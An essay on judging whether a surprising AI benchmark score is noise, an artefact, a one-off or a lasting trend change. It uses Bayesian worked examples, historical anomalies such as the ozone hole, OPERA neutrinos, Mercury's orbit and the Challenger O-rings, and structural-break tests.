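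If the prior and the errors are both Cauchy, a reading of 10 produces a revised belief with two equal peaks, one near 0 and one near 10, each almost seven times as high as the point midway between them. These two peaks describe the forecaster's position better than any single estimate would, and the average, 5, is the least likely value between them.

So the answer depends on which tail is heavier, and we may not be able to learn that from past data. Eight scores within a point of the trend line contain almost no information about how often a benchmark goes badly wrong or how often a trend breaks. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) uses heavy-tailed priors because it assumes the data can be trusted, but a forecaster with one strange benchmark score can't assume this.

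A reading that the forecaster has dismissed can still affect later forecasts. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) finds that an extreme outlier stops influencing the fitted line but leaves behind a factor of σ^ν, where σ is the scale of the errors and ν is smaller when the errors have heavier tails. This factor favours larger values of σ, so the next prediction interval should be somewhat wider.

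In *Rejection of Outliers*, Anscombe (1960) compared rules for rejecting outliers to insurance policies, with the premium being the accuracy lost when nothing is wrong with the data. In the table, a reading of 2 moves the estimate by 1.0 if the forecaster assumes normal errors, but by only 0.7 if the forecaster allows for wild errors by assuming a Cauchy distribution. A distribution with lighter tails than the Cauchy would lose less accuracy.

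The proofs cover only the limit in which an observation moves infinitely far from the trend, and O'Hagan and Pericchi warned in 2012 that the proofs fell far short of covering the complicated models statisticians routinely use. Researchers are still extending them. Pia and Vanhatalo (2026), in *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models*, study the same question for counts, which is how incidents are usually recorded.

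### Four explanations of one reading

Heavy tails determine whether the estimate follows the trend or the reading, but they don't show what caused the reading. A risk assessor needs to know the cause because a leaked test and a lasting acceleration call for different responses. Box (1979) argued in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* that statisticians should keep their ordinary estimation methods and build likely failures into the model.

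In "A Bayesian Approach to Some Outlier Problems" (1968), George Box and George Tiao assumed that most errors come from a narrow normal distribution, but occasionally one comes from a much wider normal distribution. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that a particular observation's error came from the wide one. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) later used computer simulation to fit this model and a version with Student's t distribution.

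The same approach works with more than two explanations. Suppose a reading lies 4 standard deviations above the trend, counting both the scatter of the data and the uncertainty of the measurement. (By that standard, the 12-hour time horizon that surprised Cotra was at most about 1.5 standard deviations above the old trend, because METR's estimate was imprecise.) The reading may be noise (ordinary scatter around an unchanged trend), an artefact, a one-off or a regime change.

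The forecaster gives each explanation a prior probability and a normal curve, centred on the trend, that describes the readings it would produce. The numbers here are invented. Noise has a spread of 1 by definition. Artefacts get a spread of 5, since a leaked test or a broken grader can cause an error of almost any size. One-offs and regime changes both get 3. Four units from its centre, a curve with spread s has height e^(−16/(2s²)) / (s√(2π)).

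| Explanation | Prior | Spread | Height at 4 | Prior × height | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.90 | 1 | 0.000134 | 0.00012 | 2% |
| Artefact | 0.06 | 5 | 0.0579 | 0.00348 | 60% |
| One-off | 0.02 | 3 | 0.0547 | 0.00109 | 19% |
| Regime change | 0.02 | 3 | 0.0547 | 0.00109 | 19% |

The products add up to 0.00578, and dividing each one by this total gives the posterior probabilities. The probability of noise drops from 90% to 2% because the reading is about 400 times less probable under noise than under the other three explanations. The reading is about equally probable under each of those three, so nearly all the probability is divided among them in the ratio of their priors, 3 to 1 to 1.

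Suppose an independent group then checks the reading. An artefact would pass the check with probability 0.1, a real effect with probability 0.9, and noise with probability 0.01. If the reading passes, artefact has a weight of 0.601 × 0.1 = 0.060, and one-off and regime change each have 0.189 × 0.9 = 0.170. Dividing these weights by 0.400, the overall probability of a pass, gives 15% for artefact and 42.5% for each of the real explanations. If the reading fails, artefact rises to 90% and regime change falls to 3%.

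The company then releases its next model, whose score fits the new line that a regime change would imply. The forecaster had given such a score a probability of 0.5 under a regime change and 0.05 under the other explanations. The first figure was only 0.5 because a single earlier score is a poor guide to where the new line runs. Multiplying each by its prior probability gives 0.425 × 0.5 = 0.212 for regime change and 0.575 × 0.05 = 0.029 for the other explanations together, so the probability of regime change rises to 88%.

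| Explanation | After the reading | After it passes the check | After the next model fits the new line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Artefact | 60% | 15% | 3% |
| One-off | 19% | 42.5% | 9% |
| Regime change | 19% | 42.5% | 88% |

A one-off and a regime change remain equally probable until the last column. Both explanations gave the same probability to the first reading and to its passing a check, so the likelihood ratio between them was 1 each time. Even if lasting changes tended to be larger than one-offs, with a spread of 5 instead of 3, the first reading would favour a regime change by a ratio of only 1.06.

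The next model's result has a likelihood ratio of 10, so the forecaster learns more about whether the change will last from one ordinary release than from any amount of work on the surprising one. If the next model had missed the new trend line, the probability of a one-off would have been 53% and the probability of a regime change 28%.

### How much the priors matter

Someone else could reasonably start from different priors. Each row of the next table changes one prior, adjusts the prior for noise to keep the total the same, and shows how the same evidence then updates the probability of a regime change.

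| Prior that differs | After the reading | After the check | After the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 42.5% | 88% |
| Regime change 0.002 instead of 0.02 | 2% | 7% | 42% |
| Regime change 0.10 instead of 0.02 | 54% | 79% | 97% |
| Artefact 0.18 instead of 0.06 | 9% | 33% | 83% |
| One-off 0.08 instead of 0.02 | 12% | 19% | 70% |

After the first reading, the estimates range from 2% to 54%, so two careful people can disagree widely about the same anomaly. Tripling the prior for artefacts lowers the estimate a lot at first but matters little by the end, because the check removes most artefacts. A higher prior for one-offs has a more lasting effect because the check doesn't rule them out.

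The prior for noise hardly matters as long as its curve is right. The forecaster mostly has to judge how common each kind of large surprise is relative to the others, for instance by counting how many past surprising scores held up when retested and how many of those the next few models matched.

The shape of the noise distribution matters more. If noise followed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than the normal, the probability that noise explains the reading would still be 59%, and the probability of regime change would be only 8%. But noise rarely produces such an extreme reading twice. If an independent check reproduced the reading, the probability of noise would fall to 3% and the probability of regime change would rise to 41%, nearly the same as in the earlier calculation. An independent check therefore makes the conclusion depend less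 on unverifiable assumptions about the tails.

### A prior of zero

If a hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Jaynes makes this point about extrasensory perception (ESP) in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), arguing that no evidence could change the mind of someone who calls it impossible.

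Forecasters rarely call a regime change impossible, but fitting a single straight line gives it a prior of zero, because the fit allows only one slope. In the example, a zero prior for regime change leaves a one-off at 74% and an artefact at 26% after the check. If the next ten AI models all fit the new line, those probabilities don't change, and the forecaster has to explain ten readings in a row as coincidences.

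A very small prior is much less harmful. With a prior of 0.002, the probability of regime change reaches 42% after the next model and 88% after the second. Even with a prior of one in a million, regime change becomes the most probable explanation once five later models fit the new line, provided that each is separate evidence.

In *Multiple hypothesis testing*, Jaynes uses a batch of widgets to show how very unexpected data can bring a dead hypothesis back to life. An inspector believes that either a third or a sixth of the widgets are defective, and gives a one-in-a-million probability that the machine has broken and 99% are defective. The inspector then finds one bad widget after another. After seven, the hypothesis that a third are defective has a probability of about 91%. Its probability then declines, because a broken machine explains an unbroken run of failures far better. The probability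 that the machine is broken is 37% after ten bad widgets and 63% after eleven.

The inspector had to consider beforehand that the machine might be broken. Nobody can list every possibility, and Box thought it futile to try. He recommended starting with a simple model that allows for the most likely failures, examining its residuals, and revising the model if the residuals show a pattern.

### Extraordinary readings and the hypothesis of error

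The hypothesis that becomes plausible again is often about the report itself. Jaynes's example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* is a published ESP experiment in which Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards, with a one in five chance of success each time. In 37,100 trials, chance alone would have given about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. The reported number was 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations higher.

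If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the likelihood ratio of about 10^136 in favour of telepathy would overwhelm any reasonable prior. But a reader of the report will also consider recording errors, selective reporting, a hidden mirror and fraud, which Jaynes groups as "deception". Deception can produce 9,410 correct guesses as easily as telepathy can, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1, and the posterior odds are about the same as the prior odds. Jaynes put the prior for ESP at one in ten billion. If the prior for deception is one in a thousand, the posterior odds are about ten million to one in favour of deception.

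A more impressive score would not have helped, because it would have made chance an even less credible explanation, and nearly all the probability that chance lost would have gone to deception. Jaynes also cites later work that supported the suspicion of deception in these experiments.

A milder version of this appears in the four-hypothesis example when only the size of the reading changes.

| Standard deviations above trend | Noise | Artefact | One-off | Regime change |
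|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 36% | 36% | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 2% | 60% | 19% | 19% |
| 6 | under 1% | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| 8 | under 1% | 90% | 5% | 5% |

A regime change is more probable after a reading of 4 than after a reading of 8, because artefacts have a wider spread than real changes. This seems right for benchmarks, where a grading bug can turn a score of zero into full marks, while real progress usually comes in smaller steps. If real changes could be just as large as artefacts, the probability of an artefact would level off at 60% as readings grew.

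The same reasoning leads people to reject true reports. Jaynes recalls that educated people, including the mathematician Laplace, did not believe in meteorites until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study. Jaynes and Larry Bretthorst met similar disbelief when their new way of analysing signals improved the resolution of nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique for studying molecules, by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought colleagues would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but they did not at first believe the real figure. The two won them over by publishing many analyses and giving away their programs, so that anyone could try the method on their own data.

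The free programs worked because they made error an unlikely explanation, as the independent check does in the four-hypothesis example. More readings from the same source could not have done that. If a company announces a score far above trend and lets nobody else test the model, outsiders remain at the 60% stage, even if the score is genuine.

### Watching many trends

Someone who follows many trends will see extreme readings even if nothing has changed. With one new reading on each of 50 independent trends with normal noise, the chance that all 50 readings fall inside their 95% prediction intervals is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance of at least one apparent anomaly is therefore about 92%.

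| At least one of 50 readings is this far above its trend | Probability if everything is normal noise |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 68% |
| 3 standard deviations | 6.5% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.16% |

The usual correction for watching many trends is to require a larger deviation before reacting. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, a forecaster who watches one trend can react to readings more than 1.6 standard deviations above it, while one who watches 50 should wait for 3.1. If each of the 50 trends gets a new reading every quarter, there are 200 readings a year, and a threshold of 3 standard deviations has a 24% chance of producing at least one false alarm in that year.

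A reading of 4 would still be very rare if noise were the only cause. But under the four-hypothesis model, each new reading has a 1.6% chance of being at least that high, mostly because of measurement artefacts. With one new reading from each of 50 trends, the chance of at least one that high is 56%. Someone who follows the whole field should therefore expect to see cases like the worked example regularly, and most of them to be artefacts.

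In a Bayesian analysis, by contrast, picking out the largest of many results does not change its posterior distribution, which Senn (2008) calls Dawid's selection paradox. A forecaster who finds the reading of 4 by searching through 50 trends gets the same 2%, 60%, 19% and 19% as someone who was watching only that trend. The prior of 0.90 for noise already reflects how ordinary most readings are, and the other 49 trends don't affect what caused this reading. This holds only if the priors suit all 50 trends. A forecaster who raises the prior for regime change after noticing which trend has jumped counts the same evidence twice.

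If forty equally good versions of a model are tested against the same trend, the best will typically score about two standard deviations above it through luck alone. A forecaster applying Bayes's rule to that score should use its probability as the best of forty scores, not as a single score. An outsider who doesn't know how many attempts there were should assign a higher prior probability to the result being an artefact.

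AI trends aren't independent. The same few models appear on most benchmarks, so one model can lie above a dozen trend lines at once, either because it is unusually strong or because its training data contained the questions from several tests. A forecaster who multiplies the likelihood ratios from a dozen benchmarks may therefore count one surprise twelve times.

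## Which anomalies in other fields signalled real change, and which were errors?

A forecaster who has to judge whether an anomaly is an artefact or a real change can look at older cases where we now know the answer. Atmospheric science, particle physics, astronomy and rocket engineering each have famous ones. In each case, capable people had good reasons for their expectation, and it took between a few months and 56 years to find out why an observation disagreed with it.

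### The Antarctic ozone hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1970s, chemists worked out that chlorine from CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this ozone. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the predicted fall in total ozone was about 1% per decade, averaged over the globe. Natural variation would have hidden a change that small for ten years or more.

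The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since 1957. The October average for 1957 to 1972 was 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead. In October 1983 the figure fell below 200 for the first time (Gavin, 2017, *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*). A loss of 1% per decade would have lowered it by only about 3 units every ten years.

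Jonathan Shanklin, a young physicist at the British Antarctic Survey, first noticed low ozone values while preparing a public display meant to show that nothing had changed. In the National Library of Scotland's *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*, he recalls that a superior thought the low values might be a one-off. Shanklin worked through a backlog of handwritten readings and found a steady decline in the spring values. The Survey had also taken a new instrument to Halley and compared it with the old one, so a failing instrument was an unlikely explanation.

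In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin pointed out in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that the reassuring forecasts came from models of the atmosphere at 30° north, which people had accepted by default as estimates for the whole world. The researchers found no change in the circulation of the lower stratosphere, and suggested that extreme cold made the air over Antarctica unusually sensitive to chlorine.

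NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region since 1978. Accounts by the scientists who processed the data show that its software flagged readings below 180 units as doubtful but kept them. The popular story that NASA missed the hole because the software deleted the low readings as errors is therefore wrong. The software calculated ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard atmospheric profiles, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 units, so it could not reliably process anything far outside that range.

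Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, described what happened in a letter printed in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). Processing ran months behind, so the team only reached the October 1983 data in the summer of 1984, when they found a jump in the number of flagged measurements. The satellite made about 50 million ozone measurements a year, and some were always bad, so one flagged measurement meant little, but a large group of them in one region and season was much harder to dismiss.

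The team suspected the satellite instrument and compared its readings with the only ground data it had for that month, from the South Pole. The station had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's figure was wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. New data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984. The team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper came out, and showed its first map of the hole in August 1985.

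In the invented example of a reading four standard deviations above trend, failing an independent check raised the probability of an artefact from 60% to 90%. NASA's team also had a reading that failed an independent check, but the check itself was faulty. The team got the right answer because it kept looking for a fault in the satellite, found none, and obtained more ground data.

Some of the British scientists remember NASA's part differently. Shanklin says in the National Library of Scotland essay that the satellite team had not looked at the data its quality control rejected. Joe Farman told an oral-history interviewer that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. The December 1984 abstract is strong evidence against this, at least for the months before the British paper. But communication was poor. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether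 satellites could confirm the low values, but the letter went to a different NASA centre, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone had passed it on.

There may have been an even earlier clue. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, remembers plotting where the processing of 1970–71 satellite data had failed and finding that unreasonably low values clustered over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour in 1978 and left the question open. Kleespies thinks the cluster was an early sign of ozone destruction, which is doubtful because Halley's October average up to 1972 was still 300 units. But nobody in 1978 could have known whether it was a real sign without following up the plot.

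Finding the cause took longer than confirming the loss. In late 1985, according to Gavin, scientists could still credibly attribute the loss to ozone-poor air rising from below or to the solar cycle. An aircraft campaign in 1987 showed that the cause was chlorine, which reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds turn into a form that destroys ozone. The finding was published 19 months after Halley's first October below 200 units. Showing that the loss covered a continent took another three months, and establishing the cause took two more years.

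### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

OPERA was an experiment in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy. It detected neutrinos, which are particles with almost no mass. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, sent them from near Geneva through 730 km of rock. Physicists expected the neutrinos' speed to differ from the speed of light by less than one part in 10^19.

In September 2011, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, on a journey of about 2.4 million nanoseconds. The statistical error was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic error was 7.4. Because these errors come from separate sources, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard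 deviations from the speed of light. If the errors were normally distributed and none were missing, chance would produce such a result about once in a billion tries.

Statistical error comes from random scatter, and averaging n events shrinks it in proportion to 1/√n. OPERA had 16,111 events, and a hundred times as many would have cut its statistical error from 6.9 to 0.7 nanoseconds. But if a clock is off by 60 nanoseconds for every event, the average is off by 60 nanoseconds too, however many events go into it, and the scatter of the data can't reveal the offset.

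The team therefore estimated the systematic error differently, by listing twelve things that could shift the result, judging how large each shift might be, and combining these estimates. It allowed 1.0 nanosecond for the optical fibres at Gran Sasso, but the main fault was in that link and caused an error of about 73 nanoseconds. A smaller fault elsewhere partly offset it.

Repeating the measurement did not expose the faulty link. CERN's ordinary pulses lasted 10.5 microseconds, about 170 times as long as the effect, so nobody could tell when a particular neutrino had set out. The team had to match the overall pattern of arrivals to the shape of the pulses, which was an obvious possible source of error. In October and November 2011, CERN sent pulses about 3 nanoseconds long, which let the team time each neutrino separately. Twenty arrived an average of 62.1 nanoseconds early. This was good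 evidence that the matching was sound, but the signals had passed through the same faulty link.

ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, received neutrinos from the same short pulses. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported seven events, which arrived on average 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than expected at light speed, with a statistical error of 4.9 and a systematic error of 9.0. ICARUS used the same satellite timing link between CERN and Gran Sasso as OPERA, but it had its own fibre, whose delay the team had measured in December 2011. Because OPERA's error arose in its own fibre link, the seven ICARUS events were better evidence of the neutrinos' speed than OPERA's 16,111.

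By then OPERA's own team had found two possible faults, which CERN announced in a February 2012 statement that Physics Today reprinted as *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012). An oscillator in the timing system might have made the effect look too small, while a poorly connected optical fibre might have made it look too large.

*Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) dated the start of the timing error using 306 muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, that had passed sideways through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. The difference between the two arrival times should have stayed constant, but from August 2008 to December 2011 it was off by roughly the size of the anomaly. All of OPERA's neutrino data came from that period, which explains why the results for 2009, 2010 and 2011 agreed so well.

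In June 2012, nine months after OPERA announced its faster-than-light result, CERN reported that OPERA and three other experiments at Gran Sasso had all measured neutrino speeds consistent with that of light. Most physicists had expected this. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away had reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA first reported, they would have arrived four years early. The comparison wasn't decisive, because those neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, but a theory that reconciled the two measurements would have had to rely heavily on ad hoc assumptions.

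### Two planets off course

In 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables predicting Uranus's position from Newton's law of gravity and the pull of the known planets. By the mid-1840s the planet was about two arcminutes from its predicted position, roughly a fifteenth of the full moon's width. Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law failed so far from the Sun.

Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge separately assumed that the law was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Each calculated the planet's position from the residuals. In 1846, 25 years after the tables were published, Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September and found Neptune that night, within a degree of the predicted position.

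In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point in its elliptical orbit closest to the Sun slowly moves round the Sun. After he allowed for the pull of the other planets, 38 arcseconds per century of this movement remained unexplained, a figure that Simon Newcomb later revised to 43. At that rate, the unexplained movement alone would take about three million years to complete one circuit.

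Le Verrier tried the explanation that had worked before, and proposed a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier accepted it as the missing planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, especially during eclipses. A few reported seeing it, but others could not confirm the sightings. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to about 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's motion, but this change later turned out to conflict with the motion of the Moon.

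Albert Einstein explained the anomaly in November 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier had reported it. In general relativity, an orbit's closest point advances on each revolution by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 revolutions in a century. Einstein had no constant to adjust, because all the quantities were already known from other measurements.

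Both anomalies were real, but neither was a regime change, because nothing in the solar system had changed. The models had always left out a planet in one case and a correction to the law of gravity in the other. A forecaster can easily mistake such an omission for a regime change if the missing factor only becomes noticeable in new conditions.

An unseen planet was the right explanation for Uranus's residuals and the wrong one for Mercury's, but the residuals alone couldn't show this. Le Verrier was reasoning from one success in one attempt. Astronomers could test each explanation by looking for the planet it predicted, and they found Neptune where it was expected but never found Vulcan. Each failed search should have lowered the probability of Vulcan, though a small planet close to the Sun is hard to see, and there was no good alternative until 1915.

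### O-rings in the cold

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to these rings, but engineers found some after the second flight, in November 1981, and after several later ones. The shuttles came back safely each time, and managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, came to regard some damage as acceptable.

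On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a very cold night forecast in Florida, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger the next morning on a call with NASA. They did not want to launch with the booster joints below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest previous flight, which had suffered some of the worst damage. NASA's managers challenged this, and others on the call knew that a flight at 75°F (24°C) had also had damage. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger took off with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C), hot gas escaped through one of them, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

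The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident reported in June 1986 that managers had compared temperatures only for the flights with O-ring damage. These were seven of the 23 flights whose boosters engineers had been able to inspect. Each flight had six main O-rings of the relevant kind.

| Joint temperature on the damaged flights | Damaged main O-rings |
|---|---|
| 53°F | 2 |
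| 57°F | 1 |
| 58°F | 1 |
| 63°F | 1 |
| 70°F | 1 |
| 70°F | 1 |
| 75°F | 2 |

The link between temperature and ring damage appears only when the flights without damage are included. Among the flights with damaged rings, the coldest and the warmest had the same number of them, but the 16 flights without damage all took place at 66°F or above.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
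|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been 0.4%. Estimating how the risk varies with temperature requires counting the flights without damage too, because we need to know how often nothing went wrong at each temperature. These flights are easy to leave out because they seem to contain no information about damage.

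Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used all 23 flights in "Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle" (1989). They related the probability p that a given O-ring would suffer damage to the temperature T in degrees Fahrenheit:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

At 60°F, each ring has a 14% probability of damage, or slightly less than one damaged ring per flight. At 31°F, the probability is 82%, or about five of the six rings. Damage alone did not destroy a shuttle, so they also estimated the chances that gas would get past the damaged ring and then make the backup ring behind it fail. They estimated that the overall risk of a catastrophic failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut the risk to around 2%.

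The 13% estimate is not very reliable, because Challenger's joints were 22 degrees colder than those on any previous flight. The usual approximation gives the 82% figure a 95% interval of about 16% to 99%. Michael Lavine objected in 1991 that other curves fit the 23 flights about as well and give quite different answers at 31°F. His criticism is fair, but it applies at least as much to the decision to launch. The shuttle's safety record came entirely from warmer days, so it could not show that 31°F was safe either.

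The engineers also had a physical reason for concern that did not depend on any curve. Cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly, so an O-ring may not close a gap in time. Thiokol had seen this in its own tests. Two weeks after the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, demonstrated it at a hearing with a piece of O-ring, a clamp and a glass of iced water.

### What separated real effects from errors

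| Case | Did the reading repeat? | Did independent evidence agree? | Was a mechanism available? | Had the old model been tested in these conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole | Yes | No at first, because of a mistake, then yes | Proposed but unproven | No |
| OPERA | Yes | No | No | Yes, extensively |
| Uranus | Yes | Yes | Yes, and correct | Partly |
| Mercury | Yes | Yes | Yes, but wrong | No |
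| O-rings | Yes | Yes, in tests of cold rubber | Yes, and correct | No |

Repetition didn't separate the error from the real effects. OPERA's result recurred every year for three years and persisted after the beam was redesigned. A faulty cable and a real effect both make a repeat very likely, so a repeat has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A failure to repeat would have been informative, because it would have pointed to noise or a one-off.

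Independent evidence did much better, as long as it didn't share the suspected source of error. For AI capability scores, rerunning a benchmark with the same questions and grader is like OPERA's second run, while having a different group test with new questions is closer to ICARUS. Costa's audit suggests that AI forecasters have few independent checks of this kind, because most of the measurements it covers came from METR's programme. An independent check can also be wrong, as the South Pole readings were, so when two instruments disagree, both need investigating.

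Having a known mechanism did not reliably show whether an anomaly was real. Requiring a proven mechanism would have meant rejecting the ozone hole until 1987 and Mercury's anomaly until 1915, but accepting any plausible one would have meant believing in the nonexistent planet Vulcan for decades. A better guide was how well people had tested the theory that the observation contradicted. Relativity had passed many tests with fast particles before the OPERA result contradicted it, whereas the ozone forecasts came from models of a different part of the world that nobody had checked against an Antarctic spring.

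The last column is closely related. The ozone over Halley, Mercury's orbit and the O-rings on a freezing morning were all outside the conditions in which the old expectation had proved reliable. Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun, where the effects that Newton's theory leaves out are strongest. A long record of small prediction errors is good evidence about similar conditions, but much weaker evidence about others. This problem arises constantly in AI forecasting, because each new frontier model is more capable than every model used to fit the trend line.

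### The anomalies nobody remembers

Four of these five anomalies were real, but that is almost no evidence of how often anomalies are real, because people remember the ones that changed a science or led to deaths. Most of the others turn out to be ordinary errors, such as a mistake in a spreadsheet.

Suppose a field produces 1,000 anomalies, of which 950 are errors and 50 are real. If people remember 60% of the real ones and 2% of the errors, the famous cases will be 30 real anomalies and 19 errors. Someone who learned the field's history from these cases would conclude that 61% of anomalies are real, when the true figure is 5%. The OPERA error became famous only because the claim was so dramatic and the team so public about it.

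The selection also affects which features seem to separate real anomalies from errors. Agreement between independent instruments looks like an excellent test partly because people have forgotten the cases in which instruments agreed by accident. In December 2015, two separate detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider recorded a slight excess of photon pairs at about the same energy, 750 billion electronvolts, which might have indicated a new particle. Physicists wrote hundreds of papers about it. By August 2016 both detectors had collected much more data and the excess, which had been noise in both, was gone.

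A field can find out how often anomalies are real only if it records them when they appear, before anyone knows which are errors. NASA's flags were such a record. The same rule flagged both bad transmissions and the ozone hole, and the satellite team could tell that something had changed because it knew how many flags a normal October produced.

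## How soon can a lasting change of trend be confirmed?

Forecasters cannot confirm a lasting change of trend when it first appears, because only later observations can distinguish it from a one-off. How long they must wait depends on how large the change is, how much the data scatter, how often new models come out, and how many false alarms they will accept.

### How quickly a doubled slope shows

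Suppose a capability index rises 13.6 points a year, close to the ECI's recent rate, and models scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of 2 points. The rate then doubles to 27.2 points a year. The gap between the new line and the old one grows by 1.13 points a month. After about 3.5 months the gap is 4 points, so a model released then should score two standard deviations above the old line. After about 7 months the gap reaches four standard deviations.

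Those figures are averages, and individual models fall above or below them. A model released at 3.5 months therefore has only a 50% chance of being more than two standard deviations above the old trend line. Models are also occasionally that high when the trend hasn't changed. A forecaster can avoid most of these false alarms by setting a higher threshold, but will then take longer to notice a real change. The table assumes a release every two months and a forecaster who knows the old trend line exactly.

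| Alarm threshold (standard deviations) | Chance of a false alarm in a year without change | Months until the gap reaches the threshold | Chance of an alarm within six months of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.3 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 7.1 | 31% |

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the old line, and any error in its slope makes the forecast less accurate the further it extends beyond the data. If the forecaster estimates the line from twelve models released two months apart, the gap takes about 4.3 months to reach two standard deviations of the forecast error, and about 9.5 months to reach four.

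A release every two months is realistic. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every 53 days, though two of the gaps were longer than three months. A standard deviation of 2 points is also reasonable. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the last model on the list, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a measurement error of about 2 points.

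If models are released two, four and six months after the change, combining all three gives 4.2 standard deviations of evidence, compared with 3.4 for the last one alone. The three models also give a rough estimate of the slope ratio, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.5, if the forecaster knows when the slope changed and is sure that the level didn't jump. If the level might have jumped too, the forecaster has to estimate the new slope from those three models alone, and the interval widens to between 0.8 and 3.2. In that case, the forecaster would know after six months that models were above the old line, but not whether the gap was still growing.

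### Comparing one line with two

In most real cases, the forecaster doesn't know when the change happened. A two-piece linear fit estimates the date along with the slopes:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − k)

Here t is the release date and k is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. A computer tries many values of k and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared residuals. Some versions add a term for a jump at k.

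Two pieces always fit at least as well as one, so the forecaster needs to know whether the improvement is more than luck would produce. The Chow test compares the sum of squared residuals from a single line, S1, with the sum from separate lines before and after the break, S2:

F = ((S1 − S2) / 2) / (S2 / (n − 4))

The 2 is the number of extra parameters, n is the number of models, and 4 is the number of parameters in two lines. Suppose 20 models give S1 = 160 and S2 = 100. Then F is 4.8, and chance alone would produce a value that high 2.3% of the time.

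The 2.3% figure holds only if the forecaster chose the break date before seeing the scores. With at least three models on each side, there are 15 places to put a break among 20 models, and the two-piece fit uses the best one. If the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one F this high would be 30%. The tests overlap heavily, so the true figure is between 2.3% and 30%.

*Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) tests for a break in an equation for forecasting US GDP. The largest test statistic over all candidate dates was 27. The threshold for significance at the 1% level is 18.5 if the date is fixed in advance and 26.7 if it is unknown, so the result just passed, with a p-value of 0.8%. But when Hansen simulated data with no break and the same sample size, a statistic that large appeared 10.6% of the time. The break date was also uncertain. The best estimate was the end of 1980, but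 the 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982 by one method and from 1981 to 2011 by another.

These tests are weakest at the end of the data, which matters most to a forecaster. Hansen recommends not looking for breaks in the first or last 15% of the sample, because estimates from only a few points are unreliable. With two years of data, that excludes the most recent three and a half months.

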